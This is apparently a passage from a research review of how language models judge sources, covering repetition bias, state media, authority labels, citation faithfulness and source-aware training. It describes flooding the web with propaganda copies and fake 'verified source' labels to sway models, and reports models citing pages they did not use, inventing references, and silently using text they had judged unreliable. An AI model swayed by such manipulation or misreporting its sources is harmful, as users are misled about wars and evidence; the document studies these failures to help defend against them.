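A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth because it keeps the records and usually has no reason to lie about them, whereas a defence ministry often has reason to lie about a war. Schuster and colleagues didn't test how models treat a ministry reporting on its own war, so we don't know whether the models would rank the ministry as highly as a registry.

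If models preferred government sources, the preference would do the most harm when officials contradict witnesses. Models would favour the Russian Defence Ministry's denials about Bucha over the accounts of residents who described the killings. They would also favour Washington's account of the second Gulf of Tonkin attack over that of James Stockdale, an American pilot who flew over the scene and later said he had seen no enemy boats. When Moscow and Kyiv contradict each other, the preference would not help models choose between them, because both sources are governments.

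Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking they found. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but write that no single ranking suits every context, that interest groups can capture institutions, and that marginalised people's accounts are sometimes more credible than the official one. A chatbot would need to distinguish a government's routine records from its claims about an enemy, which it can't do from the label "government" alone.

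### Repeating a claim

The models' preference for governments was also easy to overturn. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a different answer from social media users, which they presented in three ways. The last column shows how far each version moved the models' average preference, compared with a single table from one user.

| Condition | What the model saw against the government's table | Change in percentage points |
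|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One-table majority | One table that named both users | 6.2 |
| Repetition | The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first and third conditions, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the second, they stayed with the government.

Adding a second user's name to the table moved the models about 6 points, while printing the table again with no new source moved them 30. Repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, therefore explains most of what looks like deference to a majority. The models overvalued the second copy, which came from the same user and added no evidence. They may also have undervalued the second user, whose agreement may be some evidence.

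When a table with no source was repeated, models favored it over a sourced table that appeared once. Similarly, people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

This is the best evidence so far that flooding the web could work, since a search that returns five copies of a TASS report gives the model the same text five times. But the experiment placed exact copies side by side and required an immediate answer with no reasoning. The Pravda network's copies are often translations, and a search engine may remove duplicates before the model sees them.

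### Prompting and fine-tuning against repetition

The researchers tested whether developers could reduce this bias by telling a model to ignore repetition. They instructed models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias in every family of models, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

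They had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and kept one unchanged as a "teacher". The other, the "student", learned to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. Training minimised this loss:

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

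*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated. Training used 1,500 examples with newspapers and named people as sources and took less than an hour on one graphics card. The researchers then tested the student on government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training examples.

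Training, combined with an instruction to assess the sources' credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 (79%) when a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Both results depended on the instruction as well as the training, so training alone doesn't account for the whole improvement.

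The training also strengthened the model's preference for governments over social media users, which rose from 3.4 points to 9.1 when nothing was repeated. A developer who used this method to resist flooding might also make a chatbot more deferential to governments. The student also treated two tables from different users more like one table that named them both, so it may have learned to discount corroboration from a second user as well as repeated copies.

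Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their simple setting. Fine-tuning would be more useful for copies that are hard to spot, such as translations under different names, but they didn't test those.

### Real outlets and borrowed names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet labels, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured some outlets over others, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on the ranking. Preferences varied more between news outlets than between scientific journals or online shops. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

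A model has to recognise an outlet before the outlet's reputation can influence it. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the story carried its full name, but only 53% of the time with the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could also mislead a model with a name that resembles a trusted one.

A propagandist may not need to name a source to sway a model. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions they had answered correctly, after adding a note that "the verified source" gave a different answer. With the note added, seven of the eight models got between 45% and 88% of those questions wrong. The more authoritative the note sounded, the more often the models followed it. A state outlet or front site can easily call its own claims verified, but the label provides no evidence for them.

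The wording of a claim can change how a model responds to the source it is attributed to. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved towards clearly false claims when the source was more prestigious, and most of all when it was the World Health Organization. But when the claim allowed no exceptions, a more prestigious source pushed them further away from it.

Names may also count for more when other information is missing. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers paired an item from a favoured site with one from a disfavoured site, and one of the two met one fewer requirement. When a model chose only one item, the median rate of choosing the worse one, across models and subjects, was 68% if it came from the favoured site and 2% if it came from the disfavoured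 site. Supplying missing details about the items reduced the preference. The study didn't cover news, but early battlefield reports lack details far more often than hotel listings do.

### Ignoring text that a model can tell is unreliable

A model may recognise a bad source and still repeat its claims. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests models' media literacy with invented documents about government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents, some in the style of sources such as the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan or a fan fiction site, and others as conspiratorial texts with no source. Each document carried a web address or the word "unknown", and every prompt instructed the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources.

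The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets one unreliable document among 15 irrelevant ones and should decline to answer a question that only the unreliable document answers. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should use the reliable one. In the third, it should write a summary without using anything from the unreliable document. The table shows the range of error rates across sources.

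| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a single unreliable document | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose between conflicting documents | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Leave unreliable material out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was good at choosing the better of two documents but almost never declined to answer when given only the bad one. This matters most in a data void, where a model may have to reject even the best available source.

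The test's scoring largely follows the view that unreliable sources should be excluded. A model passes the first task only by declining to answer, so it would fail if it wrote "a fan fiction story gives the agency's budget as $9.5 billion", although no reader would be misled. In the second task, giving both figures also counts as an error. These rates therefore overstate the problem for anyone who thinks attribution is enough.

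The failures in summaries are harder to excuse. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan fiction story was not a factual source and that it should use the story's details only if another source corroborated them. No other source did, but its summary of an agency still included the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program", with no sign of where the programme came from. A state outlet's claim could enter a long summary of a war in the same way, even if the model would have rejected the claim if asked about it directly.

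Newspapers are the sources most relevant to wars, but in all 20 comparisons on the second task, models made more errors when the reliable document was in the style of the New York Times than when it was in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tried 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing a Reuters report with an article on the same subject from an unreliable site. They inserted a harmless detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it seldom gave the unreliable site's version. In one such case, it explained that Reuters was more trustworthy but still declined to choose. Declining to choose is a mistake here, but for a claim about a missile strike it would do less harm than repeating the wrong account.

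All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones in the same family, but models that reasoned before answering generally did better, particularly at choosing between documents.

### Using a source's record

Newer models show a similar gap between recognising a reliable source and relying on it. In October 2026, *What Counts as Evidence?* measured each separately in 13 models. In the main part of the test, two sources disagreed about a fact in an invented scenario, such as where an object was. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

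If the sources differ only in their records, a model should always support the one with the better record. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions provides no information, while an account from one that is right seven times out of eight is about 88% likely to be true. Swapping the records should therefore reverse every choice, a change of 100 percentage points.

Another part of the test varied the number of reports supporting one account. The account started with a single report. Next, the same report was repeated, then a second speaker passed on the same evidence, and finally the second speaker gave separate evidence. The last three columns of the table show how much each step changed the share of choices for that account, in percentage points.

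| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Repeating the report | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

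All six models could nearly always identify which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice when the records were swapped. GPT-5.4 also largely ignored the records, though it responded more strongly than the others to separate evidence. To weigh independent confirmation, a chatbot needs to use both the sources' records and separate evidence, and a model that is good at using one may be poor at using the other.

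Repetition had a much smaller effect here than the 30 points that Schuster and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave some weight to a repeated report, while GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept it. The newer models may be better at handling repetition. Copies are also easier to identify here than in most search results because the scenarios state which record each message comes from.

The models did worse when the two sources had equal records. GPT-5.4 recognised the tie only 4% of the time when both sources had been right seven times out of eight, and 83% of the time when both had been right four times out of eight. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 32% and 50% of these ties, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognised nearly all of them. A test of how chatbots treat two warring governments should therefore include ministries with equally good or equally bad records, because a model that treats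 equal records as different will favour one side without evidence.

Changing the order of the reports also shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points in favour of the account it read last, but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's. For models like Qwen3.5-27B, a search engine's ranking could determine which government's version they support.

### Telling a model how to use the evidence

Models can improve without retraining. The same researchers added a passage to the prompt that restated the facts about each source, its record and its evidence. This raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Sorting the facts into a table by source added little. Also adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 and 65 points, respectively. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether the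 evidence was independent.

This response was much stronger than the open-weight models' response to the instruction about repetition. One possible reason is that the prompt stated each source's record just before the model had to choose, whereas the earlier instruction left the model to assess the sources itself. Search results don't include such records. A developer could compile them for the main governments and armies in a war, but could not realistically do so for every local news site.

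### State media and disputed territory

Unlike these experiments, a study by Li and colleagues used real articles by governments that disagree. They tested models with their collection of state media articles and 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, and the model had to choose one of those countries. For Crimea, for example, they asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

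They varied which articles the model retrieved. It retrieved either English articles, which governments publish mainly for foreigners, or articles in other languages, which are mainly for readers at home. It drew them either from a single country's state media, chosen to match the language of the question, or from a pool of all the claimants' state media. They compared the results with answers based on Wikipedia and answers with no retrieval.

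With single-country retrieval, answers differed most between languages when the articles were in English. The researchers measured how often answers in each language agreed with Wikipedia, then compared the rate for the controlling country's language with the rates for the other claimants' languages. With Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the relative difference exceeded 100%. English articles may state positions on these disputes more strongly, or English text may influence the models more, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

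Pooling the claimants' articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian. But it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers treat as a loss of accuracy. Retrieving from state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight.

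The comparison favours Wikipedia because Wikipedia supplied both the documents and the answers counted as correct. A model that copied what it retrieved would score well with Wikipedia and badly with state media, regardless of which source was right.

Wikipedia is also a questionable standard for some of these disputes. When one country controls a territory and another has legal title to it, a model asked which country it "belongs to" must choose between the two meanings. A model that moved away from Wikipedia's answer after reading both governments' claims may have been misled, or may have switched from one meaning to the other. The options don't include the best answer about Crimea, which would state both who controls it and who has legal title.

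The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and the researchers leave newer ones to future work. The greater consistency from pooling may be the most useful result for developers, because it suggests that a chatbot should search in the languages of both sides even when the user writes in only one.

### Whether the answer shows the disagreement

Users can't judge a dispute if the chatbot doesn't mention it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. A claim counts as conflicted if some documents support it and others contradict it. An answer that acknowledges the disagreement scores better, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of what the answer says.

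In one test, three models answered 100 controversial questions using conflicting documents, and about half of the claims in their answers were conflicted. Telling GPT-5.4 Mini to give a balanced answer reduced its share of conflicted claims only from 51.3% to 50.4%, and a stronger instruction reduced it to 50.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the stronger instruction made the answers worse than no instruction.

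The method also calculates the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, and a lower share is better. Suppose a search returns ten copies of a ministry's announcement that the army has taken a town, and one report from a monitoring group that it hasn't. One of the 11 documents (9%) contradicts the claim that the army has taken the town, while ten (91%) contradict the claim that it hasn't. A developer who trained a chatbot to lower this score might teach it to side with whoever published the most copies. Removing duplicates first would fix the problem in this example, and so would an answer that attributed each report to its source.

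### Giving the model a credibility score

Developers can give a model a credibility score for each source instead of relying on the model's own judgement. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models on documents with credibility labels, an approach they called credibility-aware generation. The models learned to use the labels as they wrote, so a developer could change a document's label without retraining them.

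CrAM, another method from 2024, needed no extra training. It changed the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier word affects the next one. In selected parts of the model, it multiplied the attention to each document by a credibility score between 0 and 1, then rescaled the results. Two documents that began with equal attention and had scores of 0.2 and 1 would end up with 17% and 83% of the attention. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model through the internet usually can't use it.

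A more recent method adjusts the search results instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each document's reliability by its type of source, then multiplies that score by how closely the document matches the question. To take an invented example, a state outlet's page with a match of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, while a monitoring group's page with a match of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.63 and rank higher. The method works with any model, and developers can see why one page outranked another.

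All three methods rely on scores that someone else must set, and a fixed score for each type of source gives a ministry's boasts the same weight as its admissions. In a data void, reranking helps only if the developer also sets a minimum score for the sources the chatbot retrieves.

The reranking method has an optional step that spreads reliability scores between documents with similar content. This could catch unlabelled copies of a state outlet's report, because they would take on some of its low score. But a careful article that debunks the report will also resemble it, so the article's score could fall too.

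## Whether models know where they learned something

Developers can score a search result for credibility because it comes with a web address, but what a model learned in pretraining has none. If ChatGPT answers a question about Flight MH17 without searching, neither the model nor OpenAI can look up which articles the answer came from.

### What pretraining keeps

Every passage in pretraining changes the same weights, so nobody can later separate what came from TASS from what came from Reuters. Developers also usually train on a page's text without its address, so a model learns a source's name only if the text includes it. A newspaper might write "The Russian Defence Ministry said its troops had taken the town", while the ministry's own site may say only "Our troops have liberated the town". A model may therefore learn who made the claim from the newspaper but not from the ministry.

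### Citations from search and from memory

A model may link to a page that it read and used to write its answer, or it may answer from memory and then pick a page that agrees. Some systems search for supporting pages only after the answer is written. A model can also write a reference from memory without searching.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped produce it. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page containing that fact without having relied on it. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, and readers can't distinguish it from a faithful one by looking at it.

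If a chatbot cites a source other than the one it learned from, readers can still use the link to check the claim, but the link doesn't explain why the chatbot gave that answer. A chatbot could learn an account of a battle from copies of state media and cite a Reuters article that happens to agree, so an audit that counts links would find only Reuters.

To test whether citations were faithful, Wallat and colleagues copied words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays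 the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. They almost never moved in the control. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no more faithful. But the planted words can make a passage seem to support the claim, so some of the new citations may result from misreading rather than unfaithfulness.

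In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact in the retrieved passages to see whether the model's answer changed too. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from memory. The standard automatic check, which tests whether the cited page supports the claim, was no better than chance at detecting them, because a model answering from memory cites a page that supports its answer. Answers from memory are most likely on subjects that appear often in training text, such as Crimea or MH17.

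References that models write from memory are often wrong or invented. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on academic references and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, and that online search did not consistently improve the results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models invented references when they could search the web.

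### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could put the missing names into the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as their employers and birthplaces, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

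The training had two stages:

1. **Pretraining:** The researchers continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. In different versions, they put the identifier at the start of the document, at the end, or after every sentence. They also included copies of each document with its sentences in a different order.
2. **Instruction tuning:** They trained the model to answer questions and then give the identifier of the document that supported the answer. They used only half of the documents for this stage.

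They then asked the model about the other half of the documents. It had read these documents and their identifiers in pretraining but had never practised citing them, so it could cite them correctly only if it had linked the facts to the identifiers while reading.

With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. With random eight-digit identifiers, the second figure fell to 39.8%. The model's guesses for two people with the same surname hardly overlapped, so it probably wasn't relying on surnames alone.

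A single identifier at the start or end of the document worked badly. The researchers think the model linked it to the document as a whole, not to each fact. An identifier at the end did work if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made answers longer and slower. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Without the reordered copies, the model also failed to cite the new documents.

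Teaching models to cite the documents they learned from is harder when the documents are real. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and invented documents, and identified each document by its title. Adding the title to the text helped little outside Wikipedia, even when they repeated it after each fact. Practice questions written by a language model worked better. Some gave a title and asked about the document's contents, while others asked for facts from several documents along with their titles. The table shows the share of correct citations for a model with seven billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1, which did not have this training.

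| Source of the documents | Titles added to the text | Practice questions added | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Common Crawl | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on questions about the scientific papers but couldn't name any of the papers. The comparison with the smaller model is a little unfair, because the researchers could restrict only the smaller model to titles that existed. GPT-4.1 was better at naming Wikipedia articles, whose titles are often the name of the person or place in the question.

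About two-thirds of the citations were wrong even after practice questions added seven times as much text as the original documents contained. Citations were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the original.

Neither study shows that a model could identify who first made a claim about a war. Khalifa and colleagues gave each fact one source, whereas a Russian ministry's claim may appear on hundreds of sites. Huang and colleagues merged near-identical documents under one title. A developer who did the same with a TASS report and its copies would have to choose which outlet's name to keep, and a wrong choice would teach the model to cite a copy. A model would also need different training to give a document less weight, because being able to name the document doesn't have that effect.

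### Tracing an answer from outside

Researchers can also search the training data for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds, using an index that works like a dictionary of every phrase in them. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those with the most unusual wording. It then displays up to ten documents containing each stretch, ranked by how closely they match the whole conversation. Users can often see the original web address.

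Liu and his co-authors warn that the matching documents are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. Suppose an OLMo model writes that Russian forces "liberated the settlement of" some village. The tool might find these words on RIA Novosti's site, in the Pravda network and in a Reuters report that quotes the ministry. If developers removed any one of these pages and retrained the model, it would probably still write the same thing.

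The tool can also miss a real source, because it needs exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often could no longer trace longer passages of computer code to their source once someone had renamed the variables. Translation changes far more of the wording, so the tool would miss most of what an English answer drew from Russian text. It also needs the full training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. For their models, outsiders can only look for traces such as memorised state phrases.

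Other methods try to estimate influence directly. In simplified form, they calculate:

influence of a passage on an answer ≈ *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(passage)

Here *g* describes how training on a piece of text would change the weights, and *H* describes how sensitive the model's errors are to such changes. A passage scores highly if learning it would push the weights in the same direction as learning the answer. *H* is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

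In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to a model with eight billion parameters. To check the results, they briefly trained the model on individual sentences and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Training on the sentences the method chose raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for sentences that stated the fact.

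Many influential passages only made the answer easier to guess. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. A model might similarly report that Russia holds a village because its training data describes many Russian captures nearby, even if no training document mentions the village. It would then have no source to name.

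Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text with some sentences removed. They removed the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

The drop was small because new correct answers offset many of the losses. The first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second got 261 of these wrong but got about 158 others right, perhaps because the filter had also removed text that suggested wrong answers. About 60% of the facts the first model got right were therefore still right in the second. When the researchers estimated which training sentences had the most influence on the 261 lost facts, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact. These models were far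 smaller than commercial chatbots, and the filter may have missed some sentences, but the result supports the earlier finding that facts often don't have a single source in the training data.

### Telling its own words from the user's

A model should find it easier to identify where information came from within the current conversation, because the text is still in its context. Psychologists call a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined "reality monitoring". *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, or received one word and made up the second. It then had to identify whether it had made up the second word.

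When asked immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy for words the models had been given ranged from 48% to 100%, partly because some models had failed to copy the word correctly.

The researchers then gave the models 10 or 20 pairs before asking about any of them. The models now correctly identified 76% of the words they had been given but only 38% of their own, an average of 57%, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the models tended to say that a word had been given to them. Telling them after each answer whether they were right removed this tendency but left the average at 57%. Their confidence was also almost unrelated to whether they were right.

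Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the others, so this isn't true of every model. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, and they kept their software's default limit on conversation length, so some models may have lost the earliest pairs before the test. Remembering who supplied a word may also be harder than remembering who made a claim about a battle.

If models make the same error with claims, a chatbot could guess early in a conversation that Volnoye had probably fallen, and later treat the guess as something it had read in a user's message or on a web page.

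### When saved notes lose their sources

Some AI agents condense a conversation into short notes that they can use weeks later. An agent that has read a TASS report might save "Russia holds Volnoye" without naming TASS as the source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss with 350 pairs of customer service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a tool, an outside report or the assistant. For example, the agent would be allowed to change a user's address to Seattle only if the user had said they lived there.

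The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each of seven sets of instructions for writing notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source justified. On average, the models left out 74% of the claims that didn't come from the user, kept 18% but overstated the source's authority, and kept 8% with the source's limits intact. About two-thirds of those they kept therefore overstated the source's authority.

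The researchers then gave the models prepared notes and a task that depended on the notes. The table shows how often the models took the action when the claim's source didn't allow it and when it did.

| What the note contained | Source didn't allow the action | Source allowed the action |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
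| The claim, its source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. Naming the source in words helped only a little, but an explicit label worked well. In a full test, one model wrote the notes and another assigned the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before.

The labels record what an agent may do with a claim, not whether the claim is true. Anything that comes from a tool gets the same label, whether it is a Reuters report or a TASS report. For a question about a war, the label would need to include who made the claim, when, and whether anyone had confirmed it.

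### What a model can truthfully say

If a user asks Claude why it thinks Russia may have taken Volnoye, Claude can truthfully list the pages it found and say where it looked for confirmation, and the user can check both.

A model should be less certain about whether the pages it read produced its answer than about whether it read them. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) found that when models report whether an answer came from a document or from what they already knew, their reports depend partly on information left over from processing the document and writing the answer. The reports therefore aren't simply guesses made afterwards, but that doesn't make them reliable, and a model has no comparable record of which documents it saw in pretraining.

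If Claude answers from memory, it can say that it learned the claim from its training data and doesn't know which documents it came from. If it relies on a saved note with no source, it should say that too. It can then search for evidence, as long as it presents what it finds as support for the claim and not as where it learned it. For example, the Dutch court's judgment is good evidence that a Russian-made missile brought down Flight MH17, even if Claude learned this from a tabloid.

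## Whether training can make models discount unreliable sources

A model might learn a claim less strongly because it came from a tabloid, even if the model can't name the tabloid. If training could produce this effect, a developer could keep TASS in the training data to show a model how the Russian government talks, without teaching it TASS's claims as facts. In some experiments, models have learned to favour the more reliable of two invented sources, but in others they have accepted false claims from documents clearly labelled as false.

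### Learning which tag to trust

The most hopeful result comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took 4,000 famous people and hid most of them behind meaningless aliases, so that a model could learn who "xyz" was only from the new training text. The training had two stages:

1. **Learning the tags:** The model read definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which the random string "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. It also read questions and answers about each alias. Under one tag, the answers always fitted the definition, so xyz turned out to be a queen. Under the other tag they never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might turn out to have lived in the UK.
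2. **Reading new definitions:** The model read definitions of new aliases under both tags, this time without any questions and answers to confirm or contradict them.

The researchers then asked the model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, about the new aliases. It gave more correct answers when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings, and nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating them differently, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source while learning the facts.

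The researchers couldn't tell from the model's internal activity as it answered which tag a definition had carried. The model therefore probably discounted definitions with the unreliable tag while learning, not while answering. If so, a model could discount a source without being able to identify it.

The effect was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly who an alias was. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. It appeared only if the person's name came at the end of the definition.

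When the researchers asked who an alias was, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They can't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. With real news, a model with this flaw would learn more readily from a front site that appeared last week than from a newspaper with a perfect record.

In another version, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more strongly than the unreliable tag's true ones. If it treated governments this way, it would discount an unreliable ministry's admissions as well as its boasts.

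### Two invented news outlets

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots by two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

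When the unsourced text had always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time. That figure was 100% when the text had agreed with TechNews in 90% of cases, and 92% when it had agreed in 75%. When the outlets were equally reliable, the model still chose TechNews 60% of the time. If an outlet is right 75% of the time, always choosing it is the best way to pick one answer, but a chatbot that stated those answers as fact would be wrong a quarter of the time.

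The model only had to recall a description. The researchers also tried asking it to behave like the chatbot the more reliable outlet had described, but the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in experiments like these, models infer a source's reliability because it explains why other training text agrees or disagrees with the source. Models came to treat TechNews as reliable because unsourced text repeated its claims. A government could create the same kind of agreement for a false claim by publishing it through its news agency and in hundreds of unsigned copies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the copies first or decide which text counts as confirmation.

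### Web addresses in pretraining

Real training text isn't neatly tagged, but most web pages have an address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They trained the model to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out, because models trained only on text with addresses did badly without them.

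A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after this training, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%, so using the addresses cut the text needed by a third.

The addresses also gave users some control over the model. On a set of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, but only 53.6% with the address of 4chan. The model had therefore learned that text from the two sites differs.

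The researchers didn't test whether the model would doubt a claim it had learned from 4chan when the prompt contains no web address. Replacing each address with a random string improved the scores just as much, so the benefit came from grouping pages by site. The researchers say the model may have learned nothing about the quality of each group. Their closest test of whether it doubts unreliable claims was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Adding addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text raised it to 37.8%.

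Later work suggests that labels need to be fine-grained. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, but that quality scores and topic labels didn't. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores with more than three levels helped as much as addresses. Labels with 576 combinations of topic and format were still too coarse to help. State Media Monitor's seven levels of state control would probably be too coarse as well, at least for speeding up training. These studies tested general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether labels affect which claims a model accepts.

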